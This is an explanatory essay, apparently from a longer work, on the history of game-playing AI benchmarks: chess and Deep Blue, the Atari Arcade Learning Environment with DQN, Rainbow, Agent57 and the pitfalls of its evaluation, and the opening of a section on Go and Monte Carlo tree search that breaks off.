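Tournaments gave researchers deadlines, an audience and a chance to swap techniques. They also provided good publicity. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs in an attack on AI, so researchers arranged for him to play one called MacHack, and he lost. AI researchers publicized the loss, although it had no bearing on his argument, since he had never claimed to be a good player. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

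### Elo ratings

Chess also had a numerical scale of skill. In the 1960s the US Chess Federation adopted a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After $n$ games against B in which A scores $S$ points, A's new rating is

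$$R_A' = R_A + K(S - nE_A)$$

The constant $K$ determines how quickly ratings change. If a program rated 1,800 plays six games against a person rated 2,000, its expected score per game is 1/(1 + $10^{0.5}$), or about 0.24, which comes to 1.44 points over six games. If it scores 3 points and $K$ is 20, its rating rises by 20 × (3 − 1.44), or about 31, to 1,831.

Few other areas of AI had such a clear way to measure progress. A researcher working on language in the 1970s had no agreed way to show that this year's program was better than last year's. *Computer Chess*, an article from Dr. Dobb's, says that comparing chess to the fruit fly is apt because human play is measured.

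A chess program's rating depends only on its results. A program that chose its moves by making plans, as people do, got no credit for this if it lost. Researchers who wanted a higher rating therefore had a strong reason to choose minimax, even if they had taken up chess to study thinking.

### Deep Blue

This work culminated in IBM's Deep Blue. An earlier version lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996. The version that beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997 had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the engineers' own account, reports an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the better-known figure of 200 million, a speed the machine reached mainly in quieter positions. In three minutes it could examine every line to an average depth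 of about 12 moves, six for each side, and selected lines further.

Deep Blue's engineers describe a more complex machine than IBM does, which credits the machine's skill to brute force. The engineers gave up about two moves of depth across the whole tree to follow forcing lines much further. They had more than doubled the number of chess chips since the first match, but they spent "the vast majority" of their time on a new evaluation function. It recognized over 8,000 features of a position, many added after the engineers studied the machine's losses and its practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. When its prepared openings ran out, Deep Blue drew on a database of 700,000 recorded games.

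The victory won the Fredkin Prize, but six games are weak evidence of how much stronger one player is than another. By Elo's formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 points. A draw in the last game would have tied the match and reduced the estimated lead to zero. Ensmenger adds that Deep Blue played too few games to get an official rating before IBM dismantled it.

### McCarthy's complaint

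McCarthy had done as much as anyone to promote chess as a subject for AI. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published weeks after the match, he compared the history of computer chess to how genetics might have developed if researchers had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

He named three things that human players do and that programs would need for harder problems:

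- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but programmers gave it up around 1969 because the programs sometimes threw out good moves.
- People don't keep re-examining an idea that has already failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could reject moves by analogy in this way, but programmers dropped the method, and by 1997 programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times.
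- People divide the board into parts, think about each part and then consider how they interact. McCarthy suggested imagining a chessboard 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play on it almost as well as on a normal board, while existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

In an endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis, White can win by walking the king around a wall of pawns and capturing one from behind. Berliner used the position to argue that programs needed overall strategies, since one that looked only five moves ahead would miss the plan. In 1989 McCarthy asked participants in the world computer chess championship to try it, and all their programs solved it by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds. The programs had become better at chess, but this brought nobody closer to a program that could form the goal of going around the pawns. A person could form that goal just as easily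 if the king started further away.

Marsland, a specialist in computer chess, had already made part of McCarthy's complaint, which makes McCarthy's list hard to dismiss as nostalgia. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), the record of a conference panel, Marsland called it remarkable that nobody had significantly improved the method of analogies in 15 years, or even tried a simple form of it in a serious program.

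McCarthy blamed the contests more than the game. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing power, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that a team could win only with better ideas. He had already called for new kinds of competition in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989).

### The reply from Sutton and Schaeffer

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. Sutton's first example is chess, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, he writes, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped for a while and then held them back.

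Sutton accepts much of Ensmenger's story, including that time spent on one approach takes time from the other. They disagree about whether anything of value was lost. If Sutton is right, the programs McCarthy wanted were a dead end, and chess researchers were lucky to find this out early, on a problem where it was always clear which program had won.

On the 1991 panel, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook checkers project, predicted that conventional methods would be unable to beat the human champion for a long time, even on much faster machines, but they did so six years later. Schaeffer did list the power of brute force among chess's contributions to AI, along with iterative deepening, which searches one move deep, then two, then three. Each search puts the moves in a better order for the next, so that alpha-beta can skip more of them. He thought the technique would be useful in other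 kinds of search. Another panellist, David Wilkins, added to the list ways of building databases of solved positions and of grouping information into chunks.

Marsland defended the contests, describing twenty years of championships as a series of experiments that had shown which methods worked. He suggested that researchers working on translation and theorem proving should also test their programs against each other.

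Still, Deep Blue is an awkward example for Sutton. Its chips could only play chess, and its engineers devoted most of their final year's work to chess knowledge. Sutton says that learning played little part in it. The match is good evidence that deep search was necessary to beat Kasparov in 1997, but much weaker evidence that general methods beat human knowledge, because Deep Blue combined extensive search with a great deal of chess knowledge.

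Sutton's argument also doesn't answer McCarthy's objection that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a person to play at the same level. Someone who wants the strongest program can ignore that gap, but someone who took up chess to understand intelligence has to explain it. Although Schaeffer listed contributions from computer chess, he doubted that the results justified the effort and called most work on chess programs at the time "engineering, not science".

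### Whether chess steered the rest of AI

Minimax fairly clearly pushed other methods out of computer chess. Ensmenger's larger claim, that minimax came to dominate AI research in the middle of the twentieth century, is harder to accept. He supports it mainly with the fame of chess within the field, which doesn't show what most researchers worked on. For example, he points to how often chess comes up in books about AI and to the 981 citations of a 1973 paper on chess skill by Simon and William Chase.

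Some evidence, however, suggests that chess was marginal to AI research. The 1991 panellists complained that AI researchers did not appreciate chess, and Wilkins mentioned how little funding it received. McCarthy recalled telling an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the 1970s that a student's chess program contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The official accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. According to the Computer History Museum, the field had turned in the 1980s to expert systems, programs built from large collections of hand-written rules, while chess programmers kept building faster machines. By the time Kasparov lost, the museum says, chess programs were already largely irrelevant to the rest of AI.

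Search mattered a great deal to early AI, but chess was only one of the reasons. Newell and Simon also used search to prove theorems and solve puzzles. Researchers invented A*, the search method behind much route-finding software, for a robot. The field might well have focused on search in the 1960s even without chess.

### Checkers and backgammon

Checkers shows that the choice of game does not always commit researchers to one method. Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its own evaluation function according to the results of its games, but he thought the available methods impractical. Samuel made a similar idea work for checkers in the 1950s. His program still searched a tree, but it changed the weights in its evaluation function with experience. Lea considers this similar in concept to some recent machine learning. Chinook, the program that eventually won the checkers title,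 relied instead on deep search and a hand-tuned evaluation function.

Backgammon comes closer to what Kohler described. Two dice can fall in 21 distinguishable ways, and each roll allows about 20 moves on average, so a program that looks ahead faces about 400 possibilities at every turn. Deep search was hopeless, and a good evaluation function mattered far more than in chess. The rules of the game thus pushed Tesauro towards learning, and his program TD-Gammon learned an evaluation function through self-play.

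Machine learning also had a small role in computer chess. Deep Blue's engineers used Tesauro's earlier work on learning from expert choices to check the weights for pawns that shelter the king. They found that the hand-set weights were too low and raised them before the 1997 match.

Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had had no "second act" comparable to the fruit fly's later use in studying populations. Six years later AlphaZero, which had learned from self-play, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. This result undermines his remark about the second act. But because the rules of chess had not changed, it also supports his view that the problem was how researchers had come to approach the game.

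### An AI field that chose Go

Ensmenger suggests that choosing another game, particularly Go, might have sent AI research in a very different direction. Nobody can test this, because we can't observe what would have happened if researchers had chosen Go in 1960. The fruit fly comparison has the same weakness, since genetics also has only one history.

If AI researchers had focused on Go instead of chess, the field might have done better. Minimax would have failed quickly on a board with up to 361 possible moves, so researchers would have had to work on selecting moves and dividing up the board, which McCarthy thought Go absolutely required. But the field could at least as easily have done worse. Go programs were still only at the level of advanced amateurs in 2011, after decades of work, and the system that beat a leading professional in 2016 depended on neural networks and computing power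 that nobody had in 1960. Without the steady progress that chess offered, researchers might have given up on games or lost their funding.

Minimax also produced the champion programs in checkers and Othello, which suggests that its success was due as much to the computers of the time as to anything special about chess. But this is only weak evidence, because the three games are not independent tests. All are board games with small sets of moves and no hidden information. In a fairer test, several research groups would try the same methods on many different games.

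## Atari: repeated experiments on one shared set of games

From 2012, any research group could download the Arcade Learning Environment, run its own agent on the same few dozen Atari games and compare its scores with other groups' scores. Hundreds of papers followed, but researchers took years to find out how easily the scores could mislead them.

### One interface for many games

The Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977, had 128 bytes of working memory, and its game cartridges typically held two to four thousand bytes. A modern computer can therefore easily imitate it in software. Bellemare and colleagues built their environment on Stella, a free program that does this.

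At each step the agent receives the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed). The reward is the change in the game's score. The software also detects the end of the game. Since the inputs and outputs have the same format in every game, a researcher can write one agent and run it on all of them.

In the first experiments, people still decided much of how the agent interpreted the screen. One method divided the screen into 224 tiles and listed the colours in each, and the agent learned how much weight to give each item on the list. Learning agents of this general kind beat simple baselines, such as repeating one action, in 40 of 55 games.

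The environment can save the state of a game and return to it, so a program can search by trying out actions before choosing one. Trying every possible sequence of actions for one second of play would take about $10^{75}$ steps, but programs that searched only some of these sequences beat both the learning agents and the baselines on 49 of the 55 games. Unlike a trained agent, they needed about 15 seconds to choose each action, or 15 hours for a five-minute game, and a perfect copy of the game to experiment on.

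### How DQN learns from the screen

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind agent that relied on a neural network to interpret the screen. The team published an improved version in 2015.

DQN shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the network the last four together, because a single picture of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving. The network's first layers slide small filters across the picture, so they can detect a learned pattern anywhere in it. The last layer returns one number for each available action, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then makes the best choices it can.

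The value function for noughts and crosses rated positions, so the agent had to work out which position each move would lead to. DQN rates actions, so it can pick the highest-rated one without predicting the next screen. At first it chooses every action at random, and after a million frames it chooses one in ten that way.

To improve its estimates, DQN compares each one with a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

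Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest value the network gives to any action in $s'$. The discount $\gamma$, which is 0.99 in the 2015 version, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Suppose in Pong, a table-tennis game, the network gives moving up a value of 0.50. The agent moves up and nobody scores, so $r$ is 0. The network's values for the new situation are 0.70 for up, 0.60 for staying still and −0.20 for down. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693, so the first estimate was 0.193 too low. Training changes the weights to reduce the square of this error. If the agent had won a point on that move and the next values were the same, the target would be 1.693. If the game had ended, the target would be the reward alone.

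Over millions of updates, rewards affect the values of earlier and earlier actions, much as they did in noughts and crosses. The discount limits how far back this goes. DQN makes 15 decisions per second of play. A reward 100 decisions away, or less than seven seconds, counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its size, which is about 37%. A reward 1,000 decisions away, or a little over a minute, counts for about 0.004%.

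Earlier attempts to combine this kind of learning with neural networks had often been unstable. One cause was that successive screens are almost identical. If the agent is moving left, it mostly trains on what happens on the left of the screen, and this can set off a feedback loop. DQN uses experience replay to avoid this. It stores its last million experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and trains on small random samples of them. It can also learn from the same experience more than once.

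Another cause was that the network produced its own targets. In the Pong example, raising the value of moving up would probably also raise the values in the next, very similar situation, which would raise the target again. The 2015 version therefore adds a target network, a frozen copy of the main one. DQN computes its targets with the copy and replaces it only at intervals, so the target of 0.693 stays fixed while the main network's estimate moves towards it.

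During training, the team turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1, so that the same learning settings would suit games with very different scoring. As a result, a reward of 1,000 had the same effect on DQN's training as a reward of 1. The 2013 agent chose an action on every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it used every third because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible.

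### The results on 49 games

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games. They chose the learning settings using five of the games, then kept them fixed for all 49. For each game, they trained a new network over 50 million decisions, or 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of play at normal speed.

A professional games tester provided the human scores for comparison with DQN's. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off because DQN received no sound.

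DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games, it reached at least 75% of the human tester's score, which the team counted as comparable to human play. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side and send the ball behind the wall, where the ball destroyed many bricks on its own.

Mnih and colleagues also removed parts of the agent to find out which ones mattered. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the agent performed far worse without experience replay. Nobody replayed Deep Blue's match against Kasparov without its chips or its evaluation function, so the result couldn't show how much each contributed to the win.

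DQN was a single method that could learn many games, which is a weaker achievement than a single agent that could play them all. Plaat points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. DQN also needed hundreds of times as much practice as the human tester, who already knew about balls, walls and ladders.

### Turning many scores into one number

A score of 168 is excellent in Breakout and terrible in Seaquest, so researchers need a common scale before they can average anything. The usual choice is the human-normalized score:

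$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. The table applies this formula to the average scores that Mnih and colleagues published in 2013, when they had tested only seven games.

| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | DQN, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
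| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |

DQN scored lower than the human player in four of the seven games. The median, or middle score, in the last column is 53%, but the mean is 143%, which makes DQN look better than the human.

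Bellemare and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2012, when one of their methods had by far the best average solely because of its score in Zaxxon, a shooting game. Many later researchers preferred the median, but it ignores how well an agent does on every game except the middle one. A third option is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

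Suppose two agents get these invented human-normalized scores on five games. With only five scores, the interquartile mean drops one from each end.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5% | 10% | 60% | 70% | 1,000% | 229% | 60% | 47% |
| Agent B | 40% | 50% | 55% | 90% | 120% | 71% | 55% | 65% |

Agent A has the higher mean because of one game. It also has the higher median, though it barely learns two of the games. Agent B has the higher interquartile mean, and it would have the higher median too if its score on the third game rose slightly, from 55% to 61%. Someone looking for a method that works on most games would probably choose B, but the better choice depends on the purpose.

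### Rainbow and the benefits of a shared benchmark

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 work that also used Atari, reports that most reinforcement learning publications had relied on the Arcade Learning Environment since its release. Many of them proposed a change to DQN. Different groups had tested their changes on the same games, so it was natural to ask whether the changes would work together.

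Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one agent:

- **Double Q-learning** corrects a bias in the target. If two actions are both worth 0.5 and the network's estimates are 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum is 0.6, which is too high. Rainbow picks the action with the main network and takes its value from the target network.
- **Prioritized replay** draws more often on experiences that the network predicted badly.
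- **Dueling networks** estimate how good a situation is separately from how much better each action is than the others.
- **Multi-step learning** counts the real rewards from several decisions, three in Rainbow's case, before it relies on an estimate. News of a reward therefore spreads back faster.
- **Distributional learning** predicts the probabilities of different amounts of future reward, where DQN predicts only the average.
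- **Noisy networks** add adjustable noise to the weights, which makes the agent try different actions without choosing them purely at random.

Rainbow used the same settings on all 57 games. After 7 million frames of training, its median score across the games matched DQN's best, and after 44 million it was higher than that of every other published agent in the comparison.

The Rainbow work is some of the strongest evidence that a shared set of games helped the field. If each group had tested its idea on a different game, the Rainbow team would have found it much harder to tell which ideas to combine and whether the result was better than its parts. Chess championships also let programmers compare ideas, but they ranked whole programs, while researchers using Atari could add or remove one component and run all the games again.

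### Montezuma's Revenge and exploration

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building full of traps and may have to make hundreds of moves before scoring. An agent that starts with random moves has the same problem as in Tennis. If it had to choose the right one of 18 actions 20 times in a row, random play would succeed about once in $10^{25}$ attempts. The real odds are better because many sequences would work, but Montezuma's Revenge was still DQN's worst game compared with the human tester.

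Researchers had studied exploration long before the Atari benchmark, including the idea of rewarding a program for curiosity. The benchmark gave them a handful of well-known games on which the leading methods clearly failed, so everyone could measure the progress that came from better exploration.

One approach was to start the agent from positions that people had reached, some of which were presumably much closer to a reward than the start of the game. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) tried this in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*. Their agent did substantially better than earlier learning methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another game with rare rewards. However, the method needs a person to do part of the exploring first.

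Go-Explore, published in 2019, finds such starting points itself. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one and explores from there, so it doesn't have to repeat a long and dangerous journey by luck. Risi and Preuss describe it as a successful approach to these games. Its early version could return by restoring a saved state of the emulator, which a robot in a real building couldn't do.

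Other researchers gave the agent an extra reward for novelty. The agent Never Give Up compares each screen with a memory of the current game to calculate a short-term novelty, which fades as the game goes on. It multiplies this by a long-term novelty, which fades over the whole of training and is kept between 1 and 5. The result is a bonus, and the agent adds a fraction of it to the game's own reward. If the short-term novelty is 0.4 and the long-term novelty is 3, the bonus is 1.2. With a fraction of 0.3, finding this screen would add 0.36 to the reward even if the game's score didn't change.

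The bonus helped in games that needed exploration and hurt in some that didn't. In Surround, where an agent called R2D2 achieved the best possible score, Never Give Up played about as badly as a random agent.

### Agent57 and saturation

By 2020 the best agents beat the human tester on most of the 57 games but learned almost nothing on several of the rest. R2D2 scored higher than the tester on 52 games, and MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model, did so on 51.

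In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tackled the remaining games by training 32 policies in one agent. Some policies put a lot of weight on novelty and others almost none, and each had its own discount factor. A controller tracked which policies had recently scored well and used those more often. The agent could thus explore a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and very little in Surround without being told which game it was playing.

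The different discounts helped with games like Skiing. The player must pass through gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. But the whole reward comes at the end. With DQN's discount of 0.99, an early mistake has almost no effect on the value of the action that caused it. Agent57's discounts went up to 0.9999, at which a reward 1,000 decisions away still counts for about 90% of its full amount.

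Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues criticized some earlier work on exploration, including Go-Explore, for relying on hand-made features, knowledge of particular games or other special help, and for sometimes covering only a few games. The criticism is fair if the goal is a general method. Testing on the full set of games could show that a method solved Montezuma's Revenge but failed on others.

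The human baseline was quite low, however, since it came from one tester with two hours of practice. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compares Rainbow with human records instead. On that scale Rainbow's median is only 4.2%, though it beat the record in two games. Agent57's result therefore shows that it no longer failed completely at any game, which was its makers' main aim, but not that it played every game better than any person could.

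### Learning from two hours of play

Agent57 also needed a lot of training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports its scores after up to 90 billion frames, which would take more than 47 years to play at normal speed. In Asterix, it scored about 2,800 points after 1 billion frames and 763,000 by the end. A later agent, MEME, scored 862,000 in the same game after 200 million frames, although its score in Alien was only about a sixth of Agent57's final score.

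Some researchers tested how well agents played after limited practice. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, traces this to Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues, who in 2020 proposed a limit of 100,000 decisions per game. At four frames per decision, this is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, about as long as the human tester practised. The limit is one five-hundredth of the older standard of 200 million frames. Castro gives that standard as around 38 hours, but at 60 frames a second it is about 38 days.

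Researchers then worked on agents that learned more from each frame. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports a median score close to the original Rainbow's using a twentieth of the data, through changes such as a bigger network and larger training samples. By 2023 an agent called BBF ("bigger, better, faster") had reached superhuman performance within the two-hour limit. Castro, one of its makers, says the team also ran it for longer to check that it would keep improving and wasn't just suited to a short test.

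Exploration and learning from little data are real problems outside games, so the benchmark led researchers to work on something useful. But it also determined when they lost interest. Once agents had beaten the human score on every game, and later could beat human scores after two hours of play, better scores became harder to get and less impressive to report. Castro writes that many researchers now consider Atari saturated and have a reason to move to benchmarks where gains are easier to show.

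### Memorized moves and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In almost every game, an agent that starts from the same state and presses the same buttons at the same moments gets the same result. It can therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of actions, without responding to the screen.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally changes an action to look for a better one. In an earlier test, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

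Some researchers tried to prevent memorization by making the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start. This made no difference in Freeway, and programs like the Brute still generally did well. Machado and colleagues instead proposed "sticky actions", where the emulator has a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. An agent that responds to what is happening in the game can adjust to this, but one that replays a memorized sequence soon fails.

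The table gives average scores on five games after 50 million frames.

| Game | The Brute, normal | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, so a comparison based only on scores would have favoured a program that had learned nothing about how to play. DQN's scores hardly changed when sticky actions were added, which means that, at least on these games, it was reacting to the screen rather than replaying memorised moves.

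Machado and colleagues found other differences between experiments that made published scores hard to compare. Some groups ended a training game when the agent lost a life, and others only when it lost its last one. Some tested the final version of an agent, while others picked the best version from any point in training, which hides instability. In Centipede, for example, a simpler learning method reached a high score early on and then lost most of it, but its best version would have looked excellent.

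These details can matter as much as the algorithm. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* also tests Rainbow under the stricter rules, which require sticky actions, ignore lost lives and allow all 18 joystick actions. Rainbow's median score against human records fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is close to the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under matching rules. A researcher comparing agents tested under different rules could easily have mistaken the effect of the rules for two years of progress.

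### Luck and tuning

Two training runs of the same program can end with very different scores, because chance affects much of training, from the network's starting weights to the random actions the agent takes. MEME's average score in Bank Heist after a billion frames was 87,793, with a spread of 104,612 either side. Many groups had enough computing power for only a few runs per game, so a difference between two groups' averages may be mostly due to chance.

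Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, including Castro, made this argument in 2021. They recommended reporting the interquartile mean of all runs on all games together, with an interval showing its uncertainty. To get the interval, a researcher draws a new set of runs at random from the existing runs for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. After thousands of these draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If two agents' intervals overlap heavily, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either agent. The calculation takes almost no computation compared with training, but it only shows the uncertainty caused by having too few runs and doesn't reduce it.

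More runs don't fix the separate problem of tuning. Peter Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that results depended heavily on the shape of the network, the scale of the rewards and even whose code a researcher used. They worked mainly with simulated robots, so their study is more a general warning about reinforcement learning than a measurement of Atari.

Castro gives two examples from Atari. When Kaiser and colleagues introduced the two-hour limit, they reported that their agent SimPLe did better than Rainbow. But when Hado van Hasselt and colleagues tuned Rainbow properly for short training, they found it significantly stronger. In the second example, Castro and Johan Obando-Ceron improved DQN a good deal by replacing only the standard procedure that adjusts its weights, which is unrelated to the ideas that made DQN famous.

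In both cases, other researchers could find the mistake or the missed improvement because the games and much of the code were public. Chess programmers had fewer ways to check why a program had won.

### Altered versions of Breakout

Sticky actions test whether an agent responds to the screen, but not whether it can play a slightly different game. Risi and Preuss report that an agent trained to the level of a human expert in Breakout fails completely if the paddle's size or position is slightly different.

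A person would hardly notice such a change. DQN had learned to respond very well to the screens it was trained on, but its tunnel strategy depended on details that people consider irrelevant. This makes it hard to accept that DQN had worked out how balls and walls behave.

The failure has as much to do with the training as with the method. Training on only one version of a game doesn't teach an agent which details can vary. Risi and Preuss add that agents become considerably more general when they train on many automatically generated levels. But the standard Atari experiment trains and tests an agent on the same game, so readers couldn't detect the problem from the scores, and researchers got no credit for solving it.

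Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, argue that changing the colour of an object shouldn't significantly change the result. They suggest including such changes in the benchmark, for example by testing several versions of a game and reporting the average. Machado and colleagues took a step in this direction by adding the alternative modes and difficulty levels that Atari's designers had built into many games.

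### Castro's case for keeping Atari

In 2025, questions about what an Atari score measures were still unsettled. Castro points out that most agents communicate with the game through several layers of software, called wrappers, each with its own options. One option sets how many frames each action lasts, and another sets how many frames the agent receives at once. Changing either greatly affected DQN's results, as did the choice between all 18 actions and only those with a distinct effect in a given game.

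The defaults for some of these options differ between software packages. Two popular ones, CleanRL and StableBaselines3, end a training game when the agent loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Eight years after Machado and colleagues recommended that everyone use the same rule, two researchers could therefore still get different results from what they believe is the same experiment.

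Castro also compared DQN and Rainbow on different selections of games and found that the ranking could change dramatically. This matters because many groups save computing time by testing only some of the games, and they don't all choose the same ones. Other researchers have tried to find a small set that predicts the result on the full set, but this isn't fully reliable either. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports that the median predicted from five games did not match the true median.

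Castro still sees value in Atari, but he thinks researchers have been using it for the wrong purpose. He concedes that the benchmark may no longer be useful if the goal is to play Atari games well. But few people need a superhuman Atari player. Researchers want methods that will work on new problems, so they need to know why a method works, which games it helps with and which settings it depends on.

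He gives several reasons why an old benchmark suits such work. Reviewers know the games and can judge whether a result is surprising. The games are varied, and AI researchers didn't design them. People have also extended the environment to study new questions, with versions that hide part of the screen, allow several players or replace the joystick's fixed positions with continuous movement. Researchers can use these versions without first learning an unfamiliar benchmark. He recommends that they analyse each game separately and spend less time on overall rankings.

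Volz and Naujoks had also warned that if reviewers accept only papers that improve some measure, researchers will fit their methods to that measure and produce many small changes with small gains. On this view, saturation might be helpful, because researchers who can no longer attract attention with a higher score have to offer something else.

Castro's argument is convincing when applied to understanding the methods. The experiments that taught researchers most about DQN, such as removing its replay memory or making its actions unreliable, didn't depend on setting a record and would be just as informative today. His claim that the resulting insights will probably be useful for other kinds of AI, including large language models, is less convincing. He admits that most successful uses of reinforcement learning outside research have needed a team of experts, more than a decade after researchers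 began comparing their agents on Atari. As he believes, researchers may have learned too little about why their methods worked because they were chasing scores. But much of what they could learn from Atari may also apply only to Atari, and they can't find out which explanation is right by running more careful experiments on the same games.

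## Go: public matches and the systems behind them

Researchers could rerun each other's Atari experiments. The most famous evidence from Go is the five games AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, which nobody outside DeepMind could rerun. But DeepMind published how its programs worked, and other people later built similar ones that anyone could test.

### Why minimax failed at Go

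In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Because Go has about 250 choices per move, even alpha-beta search quickly requires too much computation. By Knuth and Moore's formula, looking eight moves ahead means examining at least 3 million positions in chess and 7.8 billion in Go.

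Scoring those positions was a bigger problem. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike. A large group may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can capture it much later. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of good play were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". Alpha-beta search had beaten the best human players at chess, checkers and Othello but never worked well in Go, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016).

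### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can estimate how good an unfinished position is by playing the game to the end many times and averaging the results, so it doesn't have to score the position directly. In each of these playthroughs, called rollouts, it quickly chooses moves for both sides, often almost at random. Rollouts had already helped produce superhuman programs for backgammon and Scrabble, but in Go they produced only weak amateur play.

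In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published methods that combine rollouts with a search tree. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

1. It follows the tree down from the current position, choosing moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
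3. It plays a rollout from there to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the running average of every move it followed on the way down.

With enough simulations, the search settles on perfect play, even though it averages their results instead of using minimax. Suppose a move loses to one of the opponent's ten replies and wins against the other nine. If the first 100 simulations are spread evenly over the replies, the move wins 90% of them. But the search also chooses the opponent's moves by their results, so it soon concentrates on the one good reply. If the next 900 simulations all go there and lose, the move's average falls to 9%.

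Plaat, whose generation of researchers had first learned minimax, recalls how strange it was to see a search "deliberately missing moves". Monte Carlo tree search can return to a move that looked bad at first because it never rules one out permanently, unlike the selective search that chess programmers had given up.

Go programs improved greatly and then stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years. The best ones already guided their search with policies trained on expert games, but these policies were simple formulas that added up features of the position. This progress fits Ensmenger's suggestion that Go would have pushed researchers towards other methods, although it came half a century after they had started on chess.

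### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and used deep neural networks to choose which moves to consider and to evaluate the resulting positions. DeepMind trained the networks in three stages.

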